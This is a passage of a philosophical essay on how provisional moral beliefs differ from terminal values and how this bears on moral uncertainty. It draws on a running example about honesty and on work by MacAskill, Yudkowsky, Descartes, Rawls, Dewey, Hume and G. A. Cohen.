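# Provisional moral beliefs and terminal values: how to tell them apart and why it matters for moral uncertainty

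## What it means to hold a moral commitment provisionally or as an end

A provisional moral belief is one that its holder treats as her best answer so far and would revise if inquiry went against it. Someone may instead treat a moral view as fixed, so that no argument will change it. Philosophers call something a person values for its own sake a terminal value. An instrumental value is something she values only because she expects it to lead to something else she values. These ideas are easy to confuse because people use the same words for all of them.

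Take Ruth, who says that lying is wrong. She was with a friend's mother when the mother died, and the death was painful. The friend now asks whether it was peaceful. A yes would be a lie, and it would comfort him. When Ruth says that lying is wrong, she may mean any of the following:

- Lying damages trust. If her friend found out, he would stop believing her, and people who tell kind lies tend to go on telling them.
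- Lying is probably wrong in itself. She thinks that the lie would wrong her friend even if he never found out, though she is not certain of this and a good argument could change her mind.
- She follows the rule for now. She has never decided whether lying is wrong, or why it would be. She needs some rule to live by, and this is the one she grew up with.
- Honesty is an end she would keep whatever the argument. She has heard clever defences of kind lies, some of which she could not answer, and they made no difference to her.

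Ruth might tell the truth in all these cases and explain herself in the same three words. The cases differ in how new facts or arguments would affect her commitment to honesty. Suppose she learns that her friend could never discover the lie. If she cared only about trust, she has lost most of her reason to tell the truth. If she thinks the lie wrongs him whether or not he finds out, her reason is as strong as before. Now suppose someone gives her an excellent argument that a kind lie wrongs nobody. If she thought lying was probably wrong in itself, she should now be less sure. If honesty is an end she would keep regardless, she can admire the argument and still tell her friend the truth.

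Ruth's commitment to honesty is terminal if she values honesty for its own sake, and instrumental if she values it for the sake of something else. Her commitment is also provisional if she would revise it when inquiry went against it, or settled if she does not treat it as open to revision by inquiry at all. A terminal commitment can be either provisional or settled, and so can an instrumental one.

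| | Provisional | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| **Terminal** | Ruth thinks lying is probably wrong in itself, and would change her mind if the arguments went the other way. | Ruth values honesty for its own sake and would keep it whatever the argument. |
| **Instrumental** | Ruth avoids lies because they damage trust, and would tell one if she learned that it did no damage. | Ruth values honesty only for the trust it protects, but she no longer reopens the question, because she is a poor judge of which lies are harmless. |

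A genuine terminal value, of the kind that people contrast with a provisional belief, is both terminal and settled.

The table leaves out the version of Ruth who follows the rule for now. She has a working assumption, a claim that someone acts on for the time being whether or not she believes it. It is clearly open to revision, but Ruth has not yet settled what honesty is for, so she belongs in neither row. Of the four commitments in the table, the settled instrumental one is the odd one. If Ruth became convinced that her fixed rule was destroying trust, she would presumably drop it, which would mean it was never completely settled. If she kept it anyway, we would start to suspect that she had come to value honesty for its own sake. Still, people do make such rules and stick to them, and someone who knows that she reasons badly under pressure has a good reason to.

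### Being unsure about what is good in itself

A value can be both terminal and provisional. This combination is the easiest to overlook because "terminal" sounds final, but people can doubt their ends as well as their means. A person can know everything relevant about the consequences of an act and still not know whether some feature of the act matters in itself.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe Alice, who can spend £20 on a pleasant restaurant meal or on four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows all the relevant facts about what the money would do, but she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she is unsure whether she must give the money away. Her uncertainty is moral because it is about what is right or valuable and would remain even if she knew all the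 non-moral facts.

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, illustrates the two kinds of doubt with two promises. In the first case, he cannot remember whether he promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house. In the second, he knows he said yes, but he was in hospital on a strong painkiller, and he wonders whether such a promise binds. Remembering the conversation would settle the first doubt, but no further fact about the conversation or the drug would settle the second, since he already has those facts. His shorter example of what he calls "purely moral" uncertainty, whether, given all the facts, he may tell a friend a white lie about a haircut, is close to Ruth's.

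Alice's doubt and Tarsney's are about obligations, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a doubt directly about ends. Someone is certain that welfare has value but unsure whether beauty does too. She wants to know whether beauty is worth having for its own sake, so it is irrelevant whether beautiful things make people happier.

Writers on the subject describe such doubts using credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The person in the example has a credence of 1 that welfare has value and a lower credence that beauty does. MacAskill and colleagues use exact numbers for convenience and think all their arguments would still hold with vaguer ones.

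Philosophers also use different words for ends, and many say "intrinsic" where others say "terminal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* gives the standard contrast with money, which is good because it buys other things. Some of those are good only for what they lead to, and the chain ends at something good for its own sake. Some philosophers prefer to call the end of the chain "final" or "telic", because "intrinsic" suggests that its value can't depend on how it relates to other things, and it might. The entry also describes constitutive value, which belongs to a thing that is part of something good but doesn't cause it. Ruth might think of honesty this way. If being truthful with her friend is part of their friendship, an undetected lie would leave his trust intact but still take away some of the friendship. The entry counts constitutive values as instrumental in a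 broad sense, although they are quite different from means in cases where a lie is certain to stay secret.

### Means and ends in a simple decision model

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave one of the clearest accounts of the difference between means and ends. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, asks the reader to imagine someone whose sister has pneumonia and who can give her penicillin. English uses the same verb for "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin", so he sets the language aside and builds a small model of a decision with four parts:

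- the possible outcomes, which are that the sister lives or that she dies;
- the possible actions, which are giving penicillin or withholding it;
- a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is: 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies;
- the probability of each outcome given each action. With penicillin she lives with probability 0.9 and dies with probability 0.1. Without it the figures are 0.3 and 0.7.

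The expected utility of an action is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability given that action, added up over all the outcomes:

EU(action) = Σ U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

Giving penicillin scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Withholding it scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. The decider gives the penicillin because that option scores higher.

The utility function here includes the sister's life, which is the terminal value, but not penicillin. The decider values penicillin only because of the probabilities, which are beliefs about how the world works. If the decider comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it cures the disease, the probabilities might swap, so that the sister lives with probability 0.3 if she gets the drug and 0.9 if she does not. Withholding penicillin now scores 0.9 and giving it scores 0.3, so the decider will fight to keep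 the drug away from her, although her living is still worth 1 and her dying is still worth 0. Instrumental values therefore change with factual beliefs, while the utility function stays the same. Similarly, if the Ruth who cares only about trust changes her beliefs about the effects of lying, her view of lying changes too.

Strictly, the four-part model contains no instrumental values, because its actions lead straight to outcomes. Adding intermediate steps brings them back. If a state of affairs usually leads to a good result, however it is brought about, a planner can save effort by aiming for that state. Yudkowsky regards instrumental value as only a shortcut of this kind, to be dropped wherever the state would not lead to the good result. For example, someone who wants to drive to the shop needs to get into the car, but would not rip the door off with a steam shovel to do it. This view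 is right for someone who can work out each case afresh without effort. It fits less well with the version of Ruth who keeps a fixed rule because she misjudges individual cases.

A person can hold something as a terminal value and still give it up when the consequences are bad enough. Yudkowsky tries a simpler definition, on which a terminal value is something a person wants regardless of its consequences, and rejects it using the example of giving his sister penicillin to save her life. If saving her would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, he would grieve, but he would not give her the penicillin. His wish to save her therefore depends on consequences, but it would be absurd to conclude that he only ever wanted her to live as a means to keeping the Earth from being swallowed.

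The model deals with this by treating the whole course of events as a single outcome. "She recovers and then the Earth is destroyed" is one outcome with one utility. Suppose her recovery adds 1 to the utility of any outcome and the Earth's survival adds 1,000. Letting her die and keeping the Earth comes to 1,000, and saving her and losing the Earth comes to 1. Her life still counts for something in itself, but the Earth's survival counts for more. A terminal value, then, adds directly to the worth of an outcome. It need not outweigh everything else, so Ruth can value honesty for its own sake and still lie to a murderer about where her friend is hiding. Honesty fits into the model only if the description of an outcome includes how it came about ("he is comforted, by a lie"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decisions under uncertainty explicitly allows outcomes to include the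 act itself.

People can have ends other than feeling good. A mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, for example, is trying to save his life. A sceptic may deny that anyone has such ends and say that Ruth tells the truth only to spare herself the guilt. Yudkowsky discusses the same claim about a mother who helps her son, supposedly for the sake of her own happiness. The sceptic may say that the mother who died must have valued that choice above the others, but this is true of anyone who chooses anything. It describes the expected utility she assigned to the act and doesn't show that the outcome she wanted was her own happiness.

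A reader commenting under the essay raised a better objection. A chess program searches some moves ahead, stops, and scores the position it has reached, which is special only because the program stopped there. The reader suggested that a person's terminal values may likewise be just the points at which she stops calculating. Another reader replied that, as Yudkowsky uses the term, only wins, losses and draws are terminal for a chess program. This reply seems right, and the scored position resembles a working assumption because its score stands in for an answer that nobody has worked out yet.

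### Doubt about the utility function

Yudkowsky's model can't represent doubt about the utility function itself, because it assigns probabilities only to the outcomes of actions and takes the utilities as given. It represents Ruth the same way, with a utility function in which lies count against an outcome, whether she thinks lying is probably wrong in itself or would keep valuing honesty whatever the argument against it.

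To represent the doubtful Ruth, we need credences over different accounts of what is valuable, which is how MacAskill and colleagues set up the problem. Giving her a smaller penalty for lying might produce sensible choices today, but it would treat her the same as someone who is sure that lying matters a little. Unlike that person, she thinks lying may matter a great deal or not at all, so she has something to find out, and a good argument might move her view a long way in either direction.

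Yudkowsky says that people don't fully know what they value or where their values came from. "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel like the same kind of moral belief, though the first may rest entirely on a prediction about crime. This is ignorance about which utility function a person has. Ruth may instead doubt whether hers is correct, which makes sense only if there is something for it to be correct about.

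Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes, and moral anti-realism is the view that there are none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this independence with two facts about a diamond. It is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks, but it is worth $1,000 only because people value it. A realist thinks the wrongness of lying is like the diamond's composition, so Ruth can be unsure about it as she might be unsure about chemistry. Some anti-realists think it is more like the diamond's price. Others think moral claims are meant to state truths but never do.

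Expressivism is the view that moral judgments express attitudes such as approval and disapproval rather than describe moral facts. The philosopher A. J. Ayer held an early version, on which saying "stealing money is wrong" is roughly like saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. An expressivist has to explain what Ruth means by "probably". She cannot just mean that she mildly disapproves, because she might be quite certain that a lie is slightly wrong, or half convinced that it is very wrong.

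Both realists and anti-realists can hold moral views provisionally or as settled ends. A realist may refuse to reconsider her commitment to honesty, and an anti-realist may be unsure what she values, or what she would value if she knew more. The forum essay *Value uncertainty* describes several forms of this doubt that don't assume any moral facts.

The same essay distinguishes uncertainty from conflict. In its example, Dana values both maximising welfare and absolutely respecting people's rights. She may try to work out which of the two she "really" holds, when in fact she holds both. Similarly, Ruth may hesitate in front of her friend because she doubts that honesty matters in itself, or because she is equally sure that both honesty and his comfort do. Her hesitation looks the same in both cases, and asking her isn't enough to tell which it is. In the first case, further thought about honesty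 might resolve it. In the second, she has no doubt about either value to resolve, but she still has to decide what to tell him.

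## The view that every moral commitment is open to revision

Some philosophers think every moral commitment is provisional, including the ones people live by and would find hardest to give up. Ruth has to answer her friend today, whether or not she has worked out what honesty is worth, but on this view she should never regard that question as closed. These philosophers can grant that some people hold settled commitments, but they think such people are making a mistake, like a doctor who refuses to hear any evidence against her favourite treatment.

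Anyone who holds this view has to explain how a person can act while everything is in doubt. In *Discourse on the method* (1637), Descartes explained how he had managed it. As a young man he decided to get rid of all his opinions at once and take back only those that reason supported. He gave his reasons in the second part of the book (available in modern English at Early Modern Texts). He had noticed that learned people disagreed about everything, and that people abroad whose views were the opposite of his used their reason at least as well as his countrymen did. He also thought that the same man, with the same mind, would have turned out differently if he had grown up in China instead of France. He concluded that convictions owe more to custom and example than to knowledge.

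He could suspend his judgment but he could not suspend his life. Someone who pulls down his house to rebuild it needs somewhere to live during the work, and Descartes wanted a temporary moral code for the same reason. It had "three or four maxims":

- Obey the laws and customs of his country, keep the religion of his childhood, and otherwise follow the most moderate opinions of the sensible people around him.
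- Act firmly once he had chosen, even on a doubtful opinion. Travellers lost in a forest should keep walking one way, even if they picked it by chance, because they will at least end up somewhere better than the middle of the forest.
- Change his desires and not the order of the world, since only his thoughts were entirely in his power.
- Spend his life cultivating his reason. He put this last, after reviewing the other occupations open to him, and it may or may not count as a maxim.

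He chose moderate opinions partly as a hedge, because if he turned out to be wrong, he would be closer to the right view than if he had picked the wrong extreme. He also avoided promises that gave up some of his freedom. He expected his judgment to improve, and he thought it senseless to bind himself to keep approving of something after it had stopped being good or he had stopped thinking it was. He says he could not have been content with other people's opinions at all if he had not meant to examine them himself later.

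Descartes, however, exempted the truths of faith and his maxims from doubt before he started, so his example falls short of the view that all commitments are revisable. The code also lasted longer than the word "provisional" suggests. Kambouchner and Rouquayrol, in *Descartes’ Ethics*, point out that he repeated the first three rules to Princess Elisabeth in 1645 and changed only the first. Instead of deferring to custom, each person should now use his own mind as well as he can to discover what to do. They think Descartes called the code imperfect because it was incomplete, with nothing on the supreme good, for example. A person can therefore hold a rule provisionally, examine it for years and end up keeping it.

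### Acting on a claim without believing it

Descartes's second maxim seems to conflict with his doubts, since it requires him to treat a doubtful opinion as certain. He adds that he will do so only for practical purposes. In the 1990s, two philosophers worked out what this qualification involves.

L. Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), distinguished believing a claim from accepting it. He held that believing a claim means being disposed to feel that it is true, while accepting it means adopting a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think. People can choose what they accept but not what they believe. A lawyer may privately think her client is guilty, yet accept for the length of the trial that he is innocent and build the whole defence on that premise.

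Michael Bratman argued in *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992) that what a person accepts may vary with what she is doing, even though her beliefs stay the same from one situation to the next. Someone planning a building project may assume that every cost will be at the top of its estimated range, because running out of money halfway would be a disaster. If a friend offered her a bet on the final bill, she would drop that assumption and rely on what she believed.

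The version of Ruth who provisionally follows the rule against lying accepts it in this sense. She may follow it without hesitation, even when doing so harms her, and still have no view about whether it is right, just as the lost traveller walks in a straight line without knowing whether he is going the right way. Firm conduct therefore does not prove a settled commitment, though people often treat it as proof.

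Acceptance explains how someone can act before she has an answer. Julia Staffel studies the attitudes people form while they are still looking for one. She calls an attitude "transitional" if someone forms it partway through her reasoning, and "terminal" if she forms it as her conclusion. (This sense of "terminal" is unrelated to terminal values.) A detective halfway through the evidence may reasonably suspect the butler, but she shouldn't arrest him yet.

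Staffel uses the distinction to say what should happen when someone learns that her reasoning may have gone wrong. Suppose Ruth has concluded that kind lies are wrong, and then discovers that she reasons badly about people she loves. On Staffel's account, Ruth is then no longer justified in holding her view as a conclusion, even though the discovery is not an argument for kind lies. She can keep the view as a transitional attitude while she rechecks her reasoning. If this is right, evidence that someone reasoned unreliably about a moral question can reopen it without a new argument for the other side. Most people have some evidence of that kind about themselves.

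### Rawls's method and its provisional fixed points

Once a question is open, Ruth needs some way of working on it. Most moral philosophers use a method that John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). They adjust principles and particular judgments to each other until the two fit, and Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* sets out the method in detail. In outline:

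1. Collect considered judgments. These are judgments someone makes confidently, when she is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain from the answer.
2. Look for general principles that would account for those judgments and extend to new cases.
3. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, change one of them. Either may give way.
4. Widen the search to rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from outside ethics, such as psychology.
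5. Stop when everything fits, and start again if something new upsets it.

Ruth might begin by setting aside whatever she thought at the bedside, when she was upset. She still thinks it would be wrong to lie to her friend about his mother's death, even if he never found out, but fine to lie to him about where they were going on the night of his surprise party. Damage to trust can't explain the first judgment, so she tries the principle that a lie wrongs someone by taking away his chance to decide how to live knowing the truth. This explains the first judgment, but it implies that the lie about the party is wrong too.

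She could accept that result and give up surprise parties. More likely she will amend the principle, so that a lie wrongs someone unless he would have agreed to it beforehand. This permits the party, but it also casts doubt on her first judgment, since her friend might well have said, if asked in advance, that he would rather hear that his mother died peacefully. Ruth now has to reconsider the judgment she felt surest of when she started.

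Rawls treated some judgments as firmer than others. He assumed his readers were convinced that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are wrong, and he expected any acceptable theory of justice to agree. He called such convictions "provisional fixed points", which guide the search for principles but can still be revised. He also allowed that a person's whole sense of justice might change radically. The philosopher Michael DePaul compares such a change to a conversion, in which someone comes to see the world as Marx or Nietzsche did and gives up most of the beliefs she began with.

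In a later book, Rawls described fixed points as judgments "we never expect to withdraw", and gave as an example Lincoln's remark that if slavery is not wrong, nothing is wrong. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022) quote this passage in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, and also say that no commitment in Rawls's method is in principle immune from revision. The two statements are compatible. I may never expect to withdraw my belief that the Earth goes round the Sun, but that is a prediction about the evidence, and I could still revise the belief if the prediction turned out to be wrong. Someone who thinks every moral commitment is revisable can describe our horror of slavery in the same way. Some people will feel that a decent person does more than predict that she will go on opposing slavery.

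### Testing ends by living with them

Ruth could follow Rawls's method by reflection alone. In the view of the American pragmatist John Dewey, she would also have to test her ends in practice. In *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), he proposed that people treat their beliefs about what is good as hypotheses, and confirm or revise them based on what happens when they act on them.

This is easy to understand for means, since anyone can find out whether penicillin works. Dewey meant it to apply to ends as well. He thought that people form an end in response to some trouble and use it to direct what they do next. When they reach it, they find out whether it resolved the trouble, what they gave up for it and what new troubles it brought. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he retold Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, the owners taste the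 meat, and people then start burning down houses whenever they want pork. Dewey used the story to argue that nobody can sensibly value the pork without regard to what it takes to get it.

Yudkowsky's model of the sick sister doesn't allow for this kind of learning, because in it experience changes only the probabilities, not the utilities. If Dewey is right, living with an outcome can also show that someone gave it the wrong utility. Ruth might spend a year telling her friends the truth, however painful, and come to think that she had valued her own clean record more than anything her honesty gave them.

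It is hard to say what makes this a discovery and not just a change. Ruth might also give up honesty after a year because she was tired. To count her new view as an improvement, she needs some standard, such as how her friendships are going, and that standard also expresses a value. Dewey would answer that she can test the standard too, by living with it and seeing what follows. The first objection to the view as a whole, discussed below, is that a person may not be able to go on like this without ever reaching something she doesn't test.

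### Why a careful person should be unsure

Descartes, Rawls and Dewey show how someone could hold all her moral views provisionally, and MacAskill and colleagues argue that she should do so on contested questions. They give three reasons. Ethics is difficult because a moral view rests on many subtle considerations, and a mistake about one can change the answer. Bias makes this worse, since people don't notice most of their own biases and correct too little for the ones they know about. Finally, people as intelligent, well read and reflective as Ruth have reached different conclusions about many moral questions, and they may have noticed something she missed.

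The third reason is overconfidence. MacAskill and colleagues cite experiments in which people who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. In one study, people who put their chance of error at one in a thousand were wrong 19% of the time, and those who put it at one in a million were wrong 13% of the time. Experts mostly do no better. Nobody can run the same test on fundamental moral beliefs, because there is no list of correct answers to check them against. MacAskill and colleagues therefore argue by analogy that if people are overconfident almost everywhere else, they are probably overconfident in ethics too. They suggest checking this indirectly by looking at people who say they are 99% sure of a moral theory and hold a different one a year later.

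The analogy is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to every moral belief. The authors acknowledge that the effect does not apply to trivially easy questions, and "is it wrong to kill an innocent adult for no reason?" may be the moral equivalent of one. They think high confidence is reasonable in that case. Their argument therefore supports serious doubt about Ruth's question and much less doubt about murder.

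Under the usual rule for updating credences, a person who is very confident in a moral view can still revise it, provided she is not completely certain. The rule multiplies her old odds by how much more likely the evidence would be if her view were true than if it were false. Suppose Ruth's credence that lying is wrong in itself is 0.999, which is odds of 999 to 1. She then hears an argument that she thinks she would be 100 times more likely to come across if she were mistaken than if she were right. Her odds fall to 999 to 100, a credence of about 0.91. A second, independent argument of the same strength would lower her credence to about 0.09. If she had started with a credence of exactly 1, neither argument would have changed it.

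Moral doubt also affects what a sensible person does, as MacAskill and colleagues show with two cases. In one, Jane is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto that she would enjoy just as much. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, but finds the opposite view plausible. The risotto is better on one view and no worse on the other, so it would be odd of her to order the foie gras.

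In the second case Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. Giving Anne all of it would bring her to a welfare level of 50, giving Charlotte all of it would bring her to 100, and splitting it would bring each of them to 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. Splitting the drug achieves 49 out of a possible 50 if chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing, and 98 out of a possible 100 if it counts fully. So splitting is slightly wrong on either view, but it still seems to be what she should do, because both other choices risk a terrible mistake. Weighing moral views against each other in general is harder.

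One might object that a good friend cares about her friend, and that Ruth would seem cold if what she really cared about was doing the right thing, whatever that turned out to be. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person values honesty and other people's welfare for their own sake, and also cares whether she is acting rightly. When she comes to see something as wrong, they say, this should lead her to change what she cares about for its own sake. If they are right, inquiry ought to be able to change her terminal values.

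However, all three arguments only give Ruth reasons to lower a credence. If she would keep valuing honesty whatever the argument, she might accept all three, lower her credence that lying is wrong, and value honesty as much as before. To criticise her, MacAskill and colleagues also need to claim that what she cares about ought to follow what she believes.

### Whether revision needs something fixed

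A person who revises a belief for a reason has to rely on something else that supplies the reason. Ruth changed her principle about lying because she trusted her judgment about the surprise party. If she then doubts that judgment, she has to rely on something further. The objector says that this chain must end in a commitment she is not revising. Some philosophers also argue that the last step must be a principle that depends on no facts.

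The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the two usual ways of stopping such a regress. Foundationalists say that some beliefs need no support from others. Coherentists say that beliefs can support each other, so a belief is justified by how well it fits with the rest. Most philosophers read Rawls as a coherentist. Even those who read him as a foundationalist take the foundations to be a person's considered judgments, which she can still revise.

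A coherentist can agree that Ruth must hold something fixed each time she revises, but deny that it has to be the same thing every time. Today she relies on the party case to correct her principle, but next year she may rely on the principle to correct her view of parties. Descartes adopted a provisional moral code to live by while he looked for certain foundations on which to rebuild his beliefs. The coherentist has no separate code to live by in the meantime, so she revises her commitments one at a time while relying on the rest.

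I find this reply convincing about moral commitments such as honesty, but I am less sure that it covers the practice of revision itself. Someone who stopped caring whether her views fitted together, or whether she had reasons for them, could not have a good reason by her own standards for doing so. Defenders of the method say that even the standards of justification are open to debate within it. They may be, but it is hard to imagine that debate without some standards already in use. If anything is permanently fixed, it is a commitment to reasoning, which would not protect any particular moral view.

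### Starting from unreasonable judgments

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) raised a different worry, that a person can revise conscientiously and end up with terrible moral views. They imagine someone whose considered judgments include the claim that morality requires us to kill at random now and then. He is calm, well informed and sincere, and has nothing to gain, so the judgment passes Rawls's tests. He then brings his other views into line with it, dropping any principle that conflicts. At the end his views fit together and he is in reflective equilibrium.

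Rechnitzer and Schmidt explain how Kelly and McGrath contrast the killer's case with science. A biologist who began with baseless ideas about fruit flies would lose them if she applied the best scientific methods correctly, because her observations of the flies would contradict them. No comparable observations correct the killer. Kelly and McGrath conclude that the starting judgments need some credibility of their own. The interesting question is then what gives them that credibility, which Rawls's method does not explain.

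Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that the mere possibility of such a case does not discredit the method, since a judgment that seems absurd to us might still be justifiable. They also think Kelly and McGrath underestimate how demanding the process is. The killer has to fit his judgment together with everything else he believes and answer other people's arguments, and the judgment is extremely unlikely to survive this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that throwing out bad judgments at the start would require moral and epistemic standards that the inquiry might later overturn.

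The second reply is better, but it depends on how the killer holds his view. If he rejects every principle that conflicts with random killing, however attractive the principle, he is treating his judgment as settled, even if he calls it provisional. If he does hold it provisionally, he has to weigh it against his other judgments, and presumably many of them count against it. Someone with no such judgments would be so unlike us that it is hard to say what would correct him.

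Even so, the objection shows that a person may be willing to revise her views and still never correct a mistake, because her revisions may go in the wrong direction. The Stanford entry cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who found that the order and wording of moral puzzles affected professional philosophers' answers, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Order and wording are not reasons to change a moral judgment, yet they influenced philosophers who were presumably as ready as anyone to change their minds for good reasons.

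### Whether moral uncertainty undermines moral realism

The arguments for doubt seem to assume that there is something to be wrong about. Moral realists think there is, but an anti-realist can argue that someone who is very unsure about morality has no right to be sure of realism either. The argument runs as follows:

1. If moral realism is to matter in practice, there must be moral truths, independent of anyone's attitudes, that settle the questions people actually dispute. These include what makes a life go well and whether it is good to create extra happy people.
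2. Someone who is morally uncertain about those questions does not clearly see what the truths are.
3. She can be justifiably confident that such truths exist only if she sees clearly what they are, or has good reason to think that careful people would agree about them under ideal conditions.
4. She has no good reason to expect such agreement. Ethics has no accepted method, and careful thinkers have disagreed about its foundations for a long time, even within the utilitarian tradition.
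5. So she cannot be both morally uncertain about those questions and justifiably confident in realism. She should either be unsure about realism too or reject it.

A realist may answer that some moral truths are obvious, such as that torturing innocent children is wrong, and that if there is one moral truth, there may be many more we have not found. The anti-realist can accept the example, but it doesn't follow that there is also a truth about how many people there should be. Moreover, truths that nobody could ever discover would make no difference to what anyone should do.

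The realist does better to attack the third premise. If I see a large grey shape behind some bushes, I can be sure it is an animal before I know whether it is an elephant or a rhino. Early chemists were in a similar position. The anti-realist replies that chemistry later developed methods that everyone accepts, which ethics has not done. The anti-realist also replies that early ideas were often too vague to refer to anything definite. For example, when someone in prehistory counted mammoths, there was no fact about whether her idea of counting included imaginary numbers.

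The anti-realist is right about the difference between ethics and chemistry today. But there were facts about what metals are made of long before anyone had a good method for finding them, and people who were confident that such facts existed were not obviously unreasonable. The third premise therefore seems too strong. It is hard to deny a weaker version, which says that long disagreement and the lack of a method should make a realist less confident.

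A person can still hold her moral views provisionally. Rawls said that his method does not presuppose objective moral truths, and someone who is unsure about realism can keep that question open too. But this uncertainty does weaken the argument from disagreement. Suppose a friend whose judgment Ruth respects has thought about honesty for as long as she has but cares more about kindness. If there is a moral truth here, his view is evidence that Ruth has missed something. If there isn't, he may just have different ends, and learning this might give her no reason to change her own.

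## The view that moral inquiry stops at ends it cannot revise

If Ruth's friend cares more about kindness than she does, and neither of them has any facts wrong, they may have nothing left to argue about. Many philosophers think moral reasoning has to stop somewhere like this, but they disagree about what it stops at. David Hume thought it stops at desires, which reasoning helps us satisfy but does not give us. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (not the Cohen who wrote about acceptance) thought it stops at principles that do not depend on any facts. Some followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein think it stops at certainties that nobody has evidence for and nobody can sensibly doubt. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

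### Hume on reason and desire

Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) that if you keep asking a person why he wants something, you must eventually reach something he wants for its own sake. If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say that he wants to stay healthy, and if you ask why he wants that, he will say that sickness is painful. But he can't say why he hates pain, because he doesn't hate it for the sake of anything else.

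He had explained why in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Ruth can work out by reasoning that a lie would comfort her friend and that he would never find out. But this will move her to act only if she already cares about his comfort, or about telling him the truth. Hume allowed that reasoning can correct a desire by showing that the thing someone wants or fears does not exist, or that her way of getting what she wants will not work. Beyond that, he thought no desire was contrary to reason, even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger.

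Counterexamples to this view are hard to find. Suppose an argument persuades Ruth that kind lies are fine. A Humean will ask why it moved her, and the answer will probably be something she already cared about, such as sparing people pointless grief. MacAskill and colleagues said that a good person also cares about acting rightly, and that this should lead her to change her other values. The Humean can agree and add that caring about acting rightly is then the end that reasoning did not supply.

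This reply is a little too easy, because if every case in which an argument moves someone proves that she already had a suitable desire, no case could count against Hume. Thomas Nagel pointed out in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that we can always credit a person with a desire to do what she did, but that the desire may result from her reasoning rather than start it.

Hume's view also allows people's ends to change. People come to want different things as they grow older or fall in love, and Ruth might stop caring about honesty after ten years in sales. Hume could explain what caused that change, but he could not call it the discovery of a mistake.

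### Working out what an end amounts to

Aristotle wrote that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, only about how. Aurel Kolnai replied in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962) that people do deliberate about their ends. In the 1970s David Wiggins argued that Aristotle had never denied this, because the Greek phrase translated as "means" also covers whatever would count as achieving the end. Someone who wants an interesting career must form some idea of what that would be for her before she can look for ways to get one, and forming that idea is part of her reasoning even though it isn't a search for means.

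Henry Richardson turned the idea into a theory in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). A person specifies an end, in his sense, by adding detail about what it requires, such as when, how and towards whom, so that anyone who achieves the detailed version also achieves the original. She chooses between versions by asking which fits best with her other ends.

Ruth wants to be honest with her friend. She might take this to mean never saying anything false to him. She could then tell him, truthfully, that a nurse was with his mother all night, and let him wrongly conclude that the night was peaceful. Or she might take it to mean never leaving him with a false picture of something he wants to know, which rules that answer out. If she settles on the stricter version because it fits better with how she thinks friends should treat each other, she has reasoned about an end. Dewey thought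 people test their ends by living with them, but Ruth can do this much by reflection alone.

A Humean would reply that Ruth used one thing she cared about, how friends should treat each other, to fill in the details of another, honesty, and that she never questioned whether to be honest. Richardson would answer that she could have questioned it. If no version of honesty had fitted with the rest of what she valued, she might have given it up.

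The Humean is right that Ruth starts from things she cares about, but she reasons her way to a more definite value than she had before. Hume's example of the man who exercises makes ends look simpler than this, because the man's final end is to avoid pain, and everyone already knows what pain is.

### Cohen's argument about facts and principles

Cohen's argument is about what supports a moral principle, and motivation does not come into it. He published it as "Facts and Principles" in 2003 and revised it for his book *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008). Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, gives Cohen's definitions. A principle is a general directive that tells people what they ought or ought not to do. A fact is any other truth that someone might reasonably think supports a principle. Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, sets out the three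 premises, which are roughly these:

1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
2. The explanation includes or implies a further principle, which a person could go on holding if she stopped believing the fact.
3. The further principle may itself rest on facts, but this does not go on for ever. The series soon reaches a principle that rests on no facts.

Cohen concludes that every principle that rests on facts rests, in the end, on a principle that does not.

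We can try this on the version of Ruth who says that lying is wrong because it damages trust. That fact supports her principle that people should not lie, presumably because people should not damage trust, which she could still believe even if she learned that lies did no damage. Asked why they should not damage trust, she might say that people who can't trust each other can't carry out their plans. This fact supports her view only if we should help people to carry out their plans. If she is asked about that too, she may say that people are happier when their plans succeed, and then she needs the principle that we should make people happier. Or she may say that helping each other is simply what people ought to do, whatever the facts are, and then the series stops. Cohen's own example starts with keeping promises. *Facts, Principles, and (Real) Politics* (Rossi, 2015) extends it, and the extended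 version moves in much the same way from helping people with their projects to their happiness.

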